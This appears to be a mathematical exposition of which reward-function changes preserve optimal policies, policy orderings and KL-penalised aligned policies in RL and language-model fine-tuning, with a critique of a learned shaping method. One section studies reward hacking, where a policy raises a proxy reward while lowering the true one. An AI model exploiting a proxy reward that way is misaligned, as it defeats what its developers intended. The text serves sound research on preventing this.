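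When an action in a given state always leads to the same next state, redistribution can change only the rewards for transitions that never happen, and the developer can set these to anything. Text generation works this way, so redistribution gives the developer of a language model no useful freedom.

### Why nothing else preserves the policy ordering

The proof describes each policy by its occupancy measure, written η. For every transition (s, a, s'), η gives the expected number of times the policy makes that transition, with later visits discounted. The expected return is then a plain weighted sum:

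J(π) = Σ η(s, a, s') R(s, a, s').

If R₁ and R₂ rank all policies alike, then J₁ must be an increasing function of J₂. An agent that tosses a coin at the start to choose between two policies has the average of their occupancy measures, so its return is halfway between theirs under both reward functions. The function from J₂ to J₁ therefore sends every halfway point to a halfway point. An increasing function that does this must be a straight line, so J₁ = aJ₂ + b with a > 0. Scaling R₂ by a, and shaping it with a potential of −b in the starting states, removes both constants. The resulting reward function may still differ from R₁, but it gives every policy exactly the same return.

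Counting dimensions shows that redistribution and shaping are the only changes to the rewards that leave every policy's return the same. With two states and two actions there are eight transitions, so a reward function is a list of eight numbers. The occupancy measures of all policies span three dimensions, which leaves five independent ways to change the rewards without affecting any policy's return. Redistribution accounts for four of them, one for each pair of state and action. Shaping accounts for the fifth, because it assigns a potential to each of the two states and the average potential of the starting states must be zero. The two kinds of change do not overlap, so together they account for all five. The general count in Skalse's doctoral thesis (2025), *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, works the same way for any finite number of states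 and actions, provided that γ is below 1 and every state is reachable.

None of the three operations depends on where episodes start. So if two reward functions rank policies the same way for one distribution of starting states, they also do so for any other distribution from which all states are still reachable, though the ranking they share may change.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) gives the same straight-line argument for prompts and responses, with no discount. The rest of the list follows quickly in that setting. Moving probability from one response to another, for a single prompt, must change the two expected rewards in the fixed ratio a. This is possible only if

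r₁(x, y) = a r₂(x, y) + f(x),

so the harmless changes are a positive scaling and a prompt-only shift. The factor a has to be the same for every prompt. Suppose half of all prompts are about coding, and one policy scores 1 point higher than its rival on those and 1.5 points lower on the rest. Doubling the rewards for coding prompts puts this policy ahead, although the best response to each prompt is the same as before.

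*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses the theorem to build a distance between reward functions that is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order.

### Keeping only the best actions

A developer who cares only about optimal policies has far more room. Skalse and colleagues proved that R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal policies in a given environment if and only if they differ by what they call an optimality-preserving transformation. This means that there is a function Ψ of states such that, for every state s and action a,

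E[R₂(s, a, S') + γΨ(S')] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. The expectation is over the next state S'.

The developer can choose any function Ψ that is zero in terminal states. Ψ becomes the new value function, which gives the value of each state under the best policy. The developer then sets the rewards so that every previously optimal action delivers exactly this value and every other action delivers less, by any amount.

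The robot at the junction is a two-state example if the second room also has the useless button. Every action except turning right ends the job, and with γ = 0.9 the best policy turns right and then finishes. Let the new values be Ψ = 10 at the junction and Ψ = 20 in the second room.

| Action | Old reward | What the condition requires | New reward chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 3 | exactly 20 | 20 |
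| Press the button | 0 | anything below 20 | 19 |
| Turn right | 0 | exactly 10 − 0.9 × 20 = −8 | −8 |
| Turn left | 1 | anything below 10 | 0 |

Turning right and finishing is now worth −8 + 0.9 × 20 = 10 and is still the best policy, but the ranking of the other policies has changed. Turning left used to be worth 1, and turning right and pressing the button was worth 0. Now turning left is worth 0, while turning right and pressing the button is worth −8 + 0.9 × 19 = 9.1.

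Under the condition, Ψ(s) is the largest value of E[R₂ + γΨ(S')] over all actions. This is the Bellman optimality equation for R₂, which has only one solution, so Ψ must be the optimal value function of R₂. The actions that reach equality are then the optimal actions under R₂, and by assumption they are also the optimal actions under R₁. Conversely, if R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal actions, the optimal value function of R₂ satisfies the condition when used as Ψ.

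Rearranging the condition shows how the different kinds of change are related. The expected reward of any action can be written as

Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(S')] − gap(s, a),

where the gap is the amount by which the action falls short of the best one in that state. Shaping changes Ψ and leaves the gaps alone. Scaling multiplies Ψ and all the gaps by the same constant. An optimality-preserving transformation can also resize each gap separately, as long as zero gaps stay zero and positive gaps stay positive. The policy ordering survives only if all the gaps grow or shrink by the same factor. In the robot example, the gap for turning left went from 1.7 to 10, while the gap for the button went from 3 to 1.

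To use this freedom, a developer has to know which actions are optimal in every state, which is usually what training is supposed to find out. Shaping and scaling don't require this knowledge. The larger class is more useful for judging a reward function learned from data, because it includes every error that would leave the optimal policies unchanged.

### When the dynamics change

Redistribution uses the transition probabilities, so its safety depends on how well the developer knows them. Suppose the robot moves to a building with a wetter floor, where it slips 30% of the time instead of 20%. Crossing still earns 1 under the original reward, but it now earns 1.5 on average under the redistributed reward, which gives 5 for a slip and 0 otherwise.

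A different redistribution would have done much more damage. With a reward of 203 for staying upright and −807 for slipping, the average in the first building is 0.8 × 203 − 0.2 × 807 = 1, so the change is harmless there. In the second building, the average is 0.7 × 203 − 0.3 × 807 = −100. The developer could have chosen numbers that produce any average in the second building while keeping it at 1 in the first.

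Skalse and colleagues proved that this works in general. For any reward function, any two sets of transition probabilities, and any target value for each state and action, some redistribution is harmless under the first set and makes the average reward under the second set equal the target wherever the two sets differ. This is possible because, for any two different probability distributions over next states, some pattern of rewards averages 0 under the first and 1 under the second. Adding the right multiple of this pattern moves the second average to the target without changing the first.

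This matters most for a learned reward function. Suppose a developer infers a reward from behaviour in a simulator and then trains a real robot on it. If the data depend on the reward only through Q-values, they cannot rule out any redistribution, so even unlimited data don't constrain which behaviour is optimal under the learned reward where the real world differs from the simulator. Skalse's thesis adds that every true reward function has a counterpart that fits the data equally well but fails once the environment changes.

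The theorem does not limit the size of the rewards, and the closer the two environments are, the larger the rewards have to be. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, moving to the wetter floor can change the expected reward of one crossing by at most 0.2. A learning method that favours small or simple reward functions may therefore do much better than the worst case, though the theorem does not guarantee this.

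The result also relies on rewards that depend on the next state. If a reward function depends only on the current state and action, no two different reward functions differ by redistribution alone. Skalse suggests that mistakes about the dynamics may then be less serious.

Some of the danger remains, because shaping and redistribution can combine into a change that ignores the next state. If the robot's second room has a potential of −10 and everything else has a potential of 0, shaping adds −9 for entering the room and +10 for any action taken there. Since turning right always leads to the room, the developer might attach the −9 to turning right. The return from turning right and finishing is then −9 + 0.9 × 13 = 2.7, as before.

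Now suppose the door on the right jams half the time, which ends the job with no reward. Under the original reward, turning right is worth 1.35 and still beats turning left. Under the edited reward, it is worth −9 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 13 = −3.15, so the robot turns left. A shaping bonus calculated from the state the robot actually reached would have been 0 when the door jammed, and turning right would have kept its value of 1.35. This makes the reward that depends on the next state safer in this case.

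Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, studies the reverse problem of which changes to the dynamics preserve the optimal actions for every possible reward function. No change does if rewards can depend on the next state and every state offers at least two actions. The proof rewards only one action, with a reward that averages 0 under the old dynamics and 1 under the new, so all actions tie under the old dynamics but not under the new.

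If rewards depend only on the state and action, some changes to the dynamics are harmless for every reward function. With two states and two actions in each, four numbers specify the transition probabilities. Batra shows that when all of these probabilities are positive, the nearby dynamics with the same optimal actions for every such reward form a two-dimensional family. Most changes to the dynamics fall outside this family, so they change the optimal actions for at least one such reward.

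### Harmless in every environment at once

Of the three operations that preserve the policy ordering, only redistribution depends on the transition probabilities. Yet shaping and positive scaling do not account for every pair of reward functions that rank policies alike in every environment with the same discount. Skalse's thesis gives an example in which both reward functions are zero except when the agent takes action a₁ in state s₁. In that case, R₁ is 1 if the agent stays in s₁ and 0.5 if it moves to s₂, while R₂ is 0.5 for staying and 1 for moving.

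The table gives the expected reward of taking a₁ in s₁ under different dynamics.

| Chance of staying in s₁ | Chance of moving to s₂ | Under R₁ | Under R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For any dynamics, the expected rewards for taking a₁ in s₁ under R₁ and R₂ are either both positive or both zero. No other action earns anything, so a policy's return is this expected reward multiplied by how often, with discounting, the policy takes a₁ in s₁. Both reward functions therefore rank policies by how often they take it, or rank all policies equal if it earns nothing. In any one environment, R₂ has the same effect as R₁ multiplied by a positive constant, but that constant varies between 0.5 and 2 across environments.

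No single combination of shaping and scaling turns R₁ into R₂. Both functions give 0 for staying in s₂, so the potential of s₂ must be zero. Both also give 0 for moving from s₂ to s₁, so the potential of s₁ must be zero too. That leaves only scaling, but the constant would have to be 0.5 for one transition and 2 for the other.

The two functions would disagree when comparing a world where a₁ always leads to s₁ with a world where it always leads to s₂. A policy never faces that choice, because it acts within one set of dynamics. Skalse shows that shaping and positive scaling are the only harmless changes under a stricter requirement. The reward functions must agree on all probability distributions over whole sequences of states and actions with the same starting state, including pairs of distributions that no single environment could produce.

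The swap in this counterexample is harmless only because there is no other reward to weigh it against. Suppose s₁ had another action that gives a reward of 0.75 wherever it leads. In an environment where both actions always lead back to s₁, the agent should take a₁ under R₁, because a₁ gives 1. Under R₂ it should take the other action, because a₁ gives only 0.5.

Skalse leaves open exactly which pairs of reward functions rank policies alike in all environments. Batra's results don't settle this because they concern changes to the dynamics. Any such pair must still pass the three-operation test in each environment separately, though the constants and potentials may differ between environments.

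More changes are harmless if only the optimal policies have to agree in every environment. Suppose three actions are available in every state and have rewards of 100, 1 and 0, regardless of the next state. Always taking the action with reward 100 is optimal under any dynamics. Swapping the rewards of the other two actions doesn't change this, but it does change which of those two is worse. This is consistent with the converse of the shaping theorem, which covers only bonuses that a developer chooses without knowing the original reward.

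### Reward functions that never disagree

Having the same policy ordering is a strict requirement, and a developer might settle for less. A proxy reward, meaning one that stands in for the true reward, could be acceptable if it merely never ranks two policies the opposite way round, even if it treats some good and bad policies as equal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) made this precise in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π' such that

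J₁(π) < J₁(π') and J₂(π) > J₂(π').

If there are no such policies, the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy's expected return can never lower the true one.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. If the proxy reward is 1 each for the attic and bedroom but 0 for the kitchen, the two rewards are unhackable as long as the robot either definitely cleans or definitely skips each room. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone gets a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but a lower true reward.

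Even the better proxy can rank a worse policy above a better one once the robot can randomise. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 from both reward functions. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with probability 0.9 earns 0.9 from the proxy and 1.9 from the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks cleaning only the attic higher by 0.1, even though it earns 0.9 less true reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that randomise, two reward functions are unhackable only if they have the same policy ordering or one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. In the space of occupancy measures, the policies with equal return under a reward function form a flat surface. If the surfaces of two reward functions cross at some policy, there is a wedge between them where one return rises and the other falls. A policy that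 gives every action some probability can be adjusted slightly in any direction, so some policies lie inside the wedge. Two non-trivial reward functions avoid this only if their surfaces coincide and their returns rise in the same direction.

For non-trivial reward functions, any change beyond the three operations creates a hackable pair. The earlier edit to the robot's rewards is an example, even though it preserved the optimal policy. Switching from a policy that turns left to one that turns right and presses the button raises the return under the edited rewards from 0 to 9.1, but lowers the return under the original rewards from 1 to 0. A training run that stops before it reaches the best policy could produce the button-pressing policy.

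Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't help, because there is still room for small adjustments in every direction. But the theorem shows only that a bad pair of policies exists, not how much true reward would be lost by moving from one to the other or whether training would ever make that move. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative.

Any finite set of policies does allow some non-trivial unhackable pairs, as in the cleaning robot example. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition particularly strict and applies it to only two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy for the proxy. The requirement is then only that the proxy and the true reward don't rank these two policies in opposite orders. This is much easier to satisfy, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the intermediate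 policies during training.

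## What a KL penalty keeps and what it breaks

Doubling every reward leaves the aligned policy unchanged without a KL penalty but can change it with one. An exact formula for the aligned policy under the penalty shows that, with β and the reference policy fixed, the policy stays the same only when the change adds an amount to the reward that depends on the prompt and not on the response. Correctly built reward shaping meets this condition because its terms add up to such an amount over a whole response.

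### The formula for the aligned policy

For a single prompt x, the policy π should maximise

Σ_y π(y|x) [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

Since r = β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β Σ_y π(y|x) log [ π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ].

The terms π_ref exp(r/β) don't add up to 1, so they aren't yet probabilities. Let Z(x) be their sum over all responses. Dividing by it gives a proper policy,

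π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

and the objective becomes

β log Z(x) − β KL(π || π*).

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only maximiser. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give this derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* and credit the result to earlier work. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) writes the objective in the final form above. The argument needs β to be positive and Z(x) to be finite, and bounded rewards guarantee that Z(x) is finite.

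In the three-response example, the reference probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the rewards are (0, 1, 2) and β = 1. The formula multiplies the reference probabilities by 1, 2.718 and 7.389, which gives 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478. Dividing these by their sum, 2.793, gives the aligned policy (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). This policy scores log 2.793 = 1.027 on the objective, slightly more than the 1.025 scored by the mixed policy (0.2, 0.3, 0.5).

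A network may be unable to represent π* exactly. The objective, averaged over prompts, is still a constant minus β times the average KL divergence from π*, so the best policy the network can represent is the one that minimizes this divergence.

The aligned policy also gives positive probability to the same responses as the reference policy. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves this and shows that the ratio between the probabilities the two policies give a response is bounded. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula keeps this ratio between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β). At β = 0.1, training can make a response at most about 22,000 times more likely, so a response with a reference probability of 10⁻³⁰ would still be practically impossible.

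### Why only prompt-only shifts are harmless

Two reward functions r and r' have the same aligned policy, for a given β and π_ref, if and only if

r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)

for some function f of the prompt, wherever π_ref(y|x) is positive.

The formula shows one direction, that adding f(x) to the reward leaves the policy unchanged. The addition multiplies every term π_ref exp(r/β), and therefore their sum Z(x), by exp(f(x)/β), so the factor cancels. Adding 5 to all three rewards in the example multiplies each term by e⁵ and leaves the policy at (0.179, 0.292, 0.529).

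For the other direction, take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

If r and r' have the same π*, their first terms are identical, so the rewards can differ only by β log Z'(x) − β log Z(x), which is the same for every response to x. Under either reward, the β log Z term cancels when two responses to x are compared, so their rewards differ by β times the difference between their log-ratios. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) uses this identity to compare ways of training on preferences.

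Anyone who knows β and both policies can calculate the gaps between rewards from this equation. In the example, log(π*/π_ref) is −1.027 for A, −0.027 for B and 0.973 for C. These are the original rewards minus 1.027, so the gaps are unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that exactly one reward function in each class equals β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π, and they build their preference-training method, DPO, on this form. The aligned policy doesn't determine the shift f(x), but the shift doesn't affect which of two policies earns more reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves a similar result for discounted problems with an entropy bonus, a reward for randomness. In that setting, every reward function that explains the observed policy gives the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and discount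 stay the same.

Under the KL penalty, reward functions with the same optimal policy π* also rank all other policies the same way by expected reward minus the penalty, which isn't guaranteed in unpenalised training. The rankings match because π* determines every policy's objective value up to a constant. A prompt-only shift therefore doesn't change how the objective ranks policies, even when training stops early or the network can't represent π*.

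Rewards for responses with a reference probability of exactly zero can take any finite value without changing the aligned policy, because it never produces those responses. But neural networks seldom assign an exact zero, so in practice the theorem usually applies to every response, although the effect on the policy may be too small to notice. A response with reference probability 10⁻³⁰ would become common only if its reward exceeded the others by about 69β. That would be a huge reward error at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 it is only 6.9.

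### Rescaling the reward is the same as changing β

The formula depends on r and β only through the ratio r/β, so multiplying the reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Doubling the rewards in the example gives (0.037, 0.163, 0.801), which is also the aligned policy for the original rewards at β = 0.5. Doubling both the rewards and β leaves the aligned policy unchanged.

A value of β is meaningless without the scale of the reward it goes with. Suppose a program grades answers as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, and a developer changes the grades to 1 and −1. The gap doubles, so the penalty is half as strong relative to the reward. If the reference policy answers correctly 20% of the time and β = 1, the aligned policy is correct 40% of the time under the old grades and 65% under the new ones. Subtracting 0.5 from both old grades would have left the aligned policy unchanged.

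If the multiplier differs between prompts, each prompt effectively gets its own β. This happens when training code divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation, as the GRPO algorithm commonly does.

Repeated fine-tuning has the same effect as scaling. After a training run, a developer may make the resulting model the new reference policy and train again on the same reward. Each round multiplies in another factor of exp(r/β), so after k rounds the result is

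π_ref(y|x) exp(k r(x, y)/β), renormalised.

This is the aligned policy for the original reference policy with a penalty of β/k. Two rounds on the three-response example give (0.037, 0.163, 0.801) again. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives this equivalence and finds that it holds in experiments for the reward model's score. However, the true reward was significantly higher with repeated resets than with one run at a lower β. The formula can't explain this difference, since both set-ups have the same aligned policy, and the paper attributes it to how optimisation proceeds.

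As β shrinks, the aligned policy concentrates on the top-scoring responses. At β = 0, the lists for unpenalised training apply instead of the formula. This case matters in practice, since *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several recent projects that improved their models without a KL penalty.

### Keeping the ranking is not enough

Raising B's reward from 1 to 1.9 still leaves C with the highest reward, B second and A last. But the aligned policy moves from (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) to (0.126, 0.504, 0.371), so B is now the most likely response. B's reward is almost as high as C's and the reference policy produces B more often, so C's small extra reward doesn't make up for the larger KL penalty of making C the most likely response.

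Changes that preserve only which response is best can also alter the aligned policy. With rewards of (1, 0, 2), C still has the highest reward, but the aligned policy is (0.433, 0.096, 0.471). An order-preserving or optimality-preserving change leaves the aligned policy unchanged only if it keeps every difference between rewards for the same prompt. When rewards take only two values, such as one for correct answers and one for wrong answers, any order-preserving change is a shift and a rescaling, so the developer can undo it by adjusting β. With three or more values, generally no single β will undo it.

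Some developers change the gaps on purpose. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, considered two good responses. People would prefer one of them to a reference response 99% of the time and the other 99.9% of the time. Under the usual model of preferences, which turns reward gaps into probabilities through the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the rewards of these two responses differ by about 2.3. At β = 1, the aligned policy therefore multiplies the odds of the better response by 10, although a person would hardly notice the difference. Wang and colleagues instead train on

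u(x, y) = log σ( r(x, y) − r_ref(x) ),

where r_ref(x) is the reward of a response that counts as good enough. This keeps the ranking but flattens the gaps among high-scoring responses, so the odds rise by a factor of only 1.01.

Subtracting r_ref(x) is essential because a prompt-only shift in the rewards can change the aligned policy once a non-linear function is applied. Without the subtraction, applying log σ to the rewards (0, 1, 2) gives an aligned policy of (0.387, 0.340, 0.273). Adding 5 to the rewards first gives (0.499, 0.301, 0.201), which is almost the reference policy, because log σ is nearly flat at such high rewards. Subtracting r_ref(x) cancels the shift, because the shift changes r_ref(x) by the same amount as the other rewards.

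The transformation also changes the effect of adding several rewards. Suppose one response beats its reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw rewards have the same total, so the aligned policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference policy. Transformed rewards multiply that ratio by about 1.8 in favor of the balanced response.

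Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model on raw and transformed rewards at many penalty strengths. When they combined helpfulness and harmlessness, the transformed rewards gave better results at every level of drift from the starting model, according to evaluator models not used in training. If order-preserving changes to the reward did not change the aligned policy, the method could have affected only how training proceeded.

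### Noise with the right average

Random errors in the reward don't change the aligned policy if they average to zero for each response, because the objective depends only on the expected reward. If a grader gives C either 0 or 4 with equal chance instead of always giving 2, the aligned policy is still (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), although finding it in training will take more samples. This invariance is the single-response version of S'-redistribution.

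The average has to be right for the reward that enters the objective, after any processing by the training code. If the code caps scores at 3, the noisy grader's average for C falls from 2 to 1.5, and the aligned policy becomes (0.226, 0.369, 0.405).

Exponentiating noisy scores also changes the policy. A developer might skip training, draw responses from the reference policy and weight each one by exp(r/β). With exact rewards, this reproduces the aligned policy. With the noisy grader, the average weight of C is (1 + e⁴)/2 = 27.8 instead of e² = 7.4, and the resulting policy is (0.073, 0.119, 0.809). C gets too much weight because an error that raises the score increases exp(r/β) more than an equally large error in the other direction decreases it.

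### Shaping token by token

When the policy chooses one token at a time, the aligned policy has the same form as before, with Q-values in place of rewards:

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β ),

V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp( Q(s, a)/β ).

Here Q and V include future penalties as well as future rewards. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proved that adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to each reward lowers both Q(s, a) and V(s) by Φ(s). The difference Q − V stays the same, and so does the optimal policy. They proved the same shift for every other policy, so a suboptimal policy falls short of the optimum by the same amount as before.

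Adamczyk and colleagues also state that no other added term preserves the policy. That claim is too strong when next states are random, because S'-redistribution can't change the policy either, and in general it isn't shaping. The edit to the rewards of the robot on the wet floor is an example of S'-redistribution.

Skalse and colleagues show that, when a policy maximises reward plus an entropy bonus of fixed weight, two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if some combination of S'-redistribution and potential-based shaping turns one into the other. Their theorem assumes a discount below 1 and no reference policy, but it extends easily to a KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues show in *From r to Q* that a KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus an extra reward of β log π_ref(a|s) for each token. This extra reward is the same for every reward function, so it cancels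 when comparing two of them. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, obtain the corresponding result for reasoning steps, where all rewards with the same aligned policy differ only by discounted shaping.

Text generation usually has no discount, so it needs its own argument. Since the aligned policy depends only on the total reward of each response, an edit to the token rewards is harmless exactly when it adds the same total, f(x), to every response to prompt x. Any such edit is shaping. To see this, let D(s) be the total added up to state s. This is well defined because a state in text generation is the text so far, so there is only one way to reach it. Then set

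Φ(s) = D(s) − f(x).

The reward added for each token is now Φ(s') − Φ(s). The potential Φ is −f(x) at the prompt and zero at the end of every response, where D has reached f(x). The token-level theorem and the prompt-only-shift theorem therefore describe the same harmless changes.

For example, a developer can give 0.5 for a correct intermediate step and subtract 0.5 from the final score of every response that contains that step. This moves some of the reward earlier without changing any total. Giving the 0.5 without subtracting it later favours responses with the step. Kim and colleagues point out that the potentials still matter in comparisons of unfinished reasoning, because they don't simply cancel there.

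The guarantee has two conditions: the bonus must use the objective's discount, and Φ must be zero at the end. Suppose the objective has no discount but the developer uses γ < 1 in the bonus. For a response that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the bonuses add up to

γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) − (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + … + Φ(s_(T−1))].

Only −Φ(s₀) depends on the prompt alone. Setting Φ(s_T) to zero removes the first term, and setting γ to 1 removes the bracket. Any other terms that remain change the policy. If they sum to δ for a response, they multiply its relative probability by exp(δ/β).

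Leaving γ at 0.99 in the bonus adds a length penalty when potentials are positive. If Φ is 1 at every unfinished state after the prompt and 0 at the end, a response of 100 tokens loses 0.99 and one of 500 tokens loses 4.99. At β = 1, this lowers the longer response's probability relative to the shorter one's by a factor of about 55. The bonus should use the same discount as the objective, even if the training code uses a lower one to estimate advantages.

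A potential left over at the end of a response is as harmful as a wrong reward. With γ = 1, suppose B ends with a potential of 0.9, while A and C end with 0. The developer is then training on rewards of 0 for A, 1.9 for B and 2 for C, plus a constant shared by all three, and B becomes the most likely response.

### A constant for every token

Adding c to the reward for each token adds c|y| to the total, where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. The new aligned policy is

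π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) exp(c|y|/β), renormalised.

A positive per-token constant c favours long responses, and a negative one favours short responses. The size of the effect depends on c/β, where β is the KL coefficient. At β = 0.1 and c = 0.01, each extra token makes a response 10.5% more likely relative to the others, and 100 extra tokens make it about 22,000 times more likely. If all responses to a prompt have the same length, the constant shifts their rewards equally and leaves the policy unchanged.

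Suppose the reference model stops with probability 0.005 after every token, whatever it has written, so its responses average 200 tokens. If no other reward depends on length, a per-token bonus c with c/β = 0.0025 raises the average to about 400 tokens. When c/β reaches about 0.005, the factor exp(c|y|/β) grows as fast as the probability of long responses falls, so Z(x) is infinite and there is no aligned policy unless the developer sets a length limit. At β = 0.1, a bonus of about 0.0005 per token is enough to cause this.

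### Trading reward against the reference policy

The penalty also creates an invariance that unpenalised training lacks. For any bounded function g(x, y), the aligned policy stays the same if we replace the reward r by r + βg and the reference policy π_ref by π_ref exp(−g), renormalised. The new reward contributes an extra factor of exp(g) to the formula for the aligned policy, which cancels the factor of exp(−g) from the new reference policy. The renormalising constant has no effect because it depends only on the prompt.

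Adamczyk and colleagues proved this for every step of a longer task. In the notation used here, a developer who switches from π_ref to another reference policy π_new can keep the aligned policy by adding

β log( π_ref(a|s) / π_new(a|s) )

to the reward. The new reference policy must give positive probability to every action that the old one allows.

In the three-response example, we can switch to a reference policy that gives each response a probability of one third. The adjusted rewards are then (0.405, 0.895, 1.489), and the aligned policy is still (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). We can also fold the rewards entirely into the reference policy, so that every response has a reward of zero and the reference policy equals the aligned policy.

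A reference policy therefore acts as part of the reward. Two laboratories that use the same reward model and the same β but start from different models are aiming for different aligned policies. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus has the same effect as keeping the penalty and subtracting β log π_ref from the reward. Over a finite set of responses, the entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) proves that a prompt-only shift in the reward leaves the aligned policy unchanged in this case too.

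### Which change is safe for which objective

The table covers changes to the rewards of a language model with no discount. "May change" means that some examples change and others don't.

| Change | Optimal policies, no penalty | Policy ordering, no penalty | Aligned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add f(x) to every response to prompt x | same | same | same |
| Multiply rewards by c > 0, with c ≠ 1 | same | same | changes, as if β became β/c |
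| Multiply rewards and β by the same c > 0 | same | same | same |
| Order-preserving change to response scores | same | may change | may change |
| Optimality-preserving change | same | may change | may change |
| Noise that averages to zero for each response | same | same | same |
| Token-level shaping with γ = 1 and Φ = 0 at the end | same | same | same |
| Token-level shaping that fails either condition | may change | may change | may change |
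| Add a constant for every token | may change | may change | changes if lengths vary |
| Replace r by r + βg and π_ref by π_ref exp(−g) | may change | may change | same |

Multiplying the rewards by c changes the aligned policy unless, for each prompt, all responses have equal rewards.

### Testing a claim of policy-invariant shaping

Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proposes a method called MeRLa that adds a learned bonus to a language model's reward. A small neural network scores each prompt and response, and the developer adds 0.3 times this score to the output of the reward model. Chu states that the bonus preserves the optimal policy because training pushes it towards a potential-based form,

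Φ(x, y) = Σ_t [ γφ(x, y up to token t) − φ(x, y before token t) ],

where φ is the potential. The theorem covers any γ between 0 and 1 and doesn't require φ to be zero at the end of a response.

Both omissions matter. The fine-tuning objective adds the bonus to the score of the finished response without a discount, so a γ below 1 leaves behind a sum of intermediate potentials. The potential of the finished response also remains. Chu's proof reduces the bonuses to a term that depends on the first and last states. The policy can affect this term, contrary to the proof's conclusion, because the last state is the finished response, which the policy chooses.

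Without a condition on the final potential, any score Φ(x, y) can be written in the required form by setting φ to zero for every unfinished response and to Φ(x, y)/γ for the finished one. The form therefore doesn't rule out any bonus, whichever responses it favours.

Adding the missing conditions would restore the theorem. With γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, the bonus sums to −φ(x), which is the same for every response to a prompt. But another part of MeRLa's training objective pushes the shaped reward to separate preferred responses from rejected ones, and a bonus that depends only on the prompt can't help with that. Whatever the network learns from this part of the objective therefore changes the aligned policy.

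The movement can be large. Chu sets β to 0.004, so a difference of 0.01 between the bonus scores of two responses changes their relative odds by a factor of exp(0.3 × 0.01/0.004), or about 2.1. A difference of 1 changes them by a factor of more than 10³².

Chu reports that adding the bonus to GRPO training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following, from 84.3% to 90.8%. This is evidence that the learned score is a useful addition to the reward, but not that the bonus leaves the aligned policy unchanged, because a bonus that met both conditions would have added the same amount to every response to a given prompt.

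## How much of a reward function preferences determine

Developers usually learn a language model's reward function from comparisons, because people find it easier to choose the better of two responses than to score either one. Comparisons of responses to the same prompt determine the differences between those responses' rewards, provided people choose in the way the learning method assumes. These differences are the only part of the reward function that affects the aligned policy. The learned reward can lead to a different aligned policy if people choose differently or never see some of the responses.

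### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard model of these choices, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, gives the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ as

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),

where σ is the logistic function. When the rewards are equal, the choice is a coin toss, and a larger gap makes it more predictable. Developers fit a reward model by adjusting its weights until the observed choices are as probable as possible.

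With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for responses A, B and C, people prefer B to A 73.1% of the time, C to B 73.1% of the time, and C to A 88.1% of the time. Anyone who knows these frequencies can recover the differences in reward. For example, B's reward exceeds A's by log(0.731/0.269) = 1. But adding the same amount f(x), which depends only on the prompt x, to all three rewards doesn't change the frequencies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that only differences in reward are identifiable from such data. Preferences therefore determine the rewards for a prompt's responses up to a shift f(x), provided that a chain of comparisons links all of those responses.

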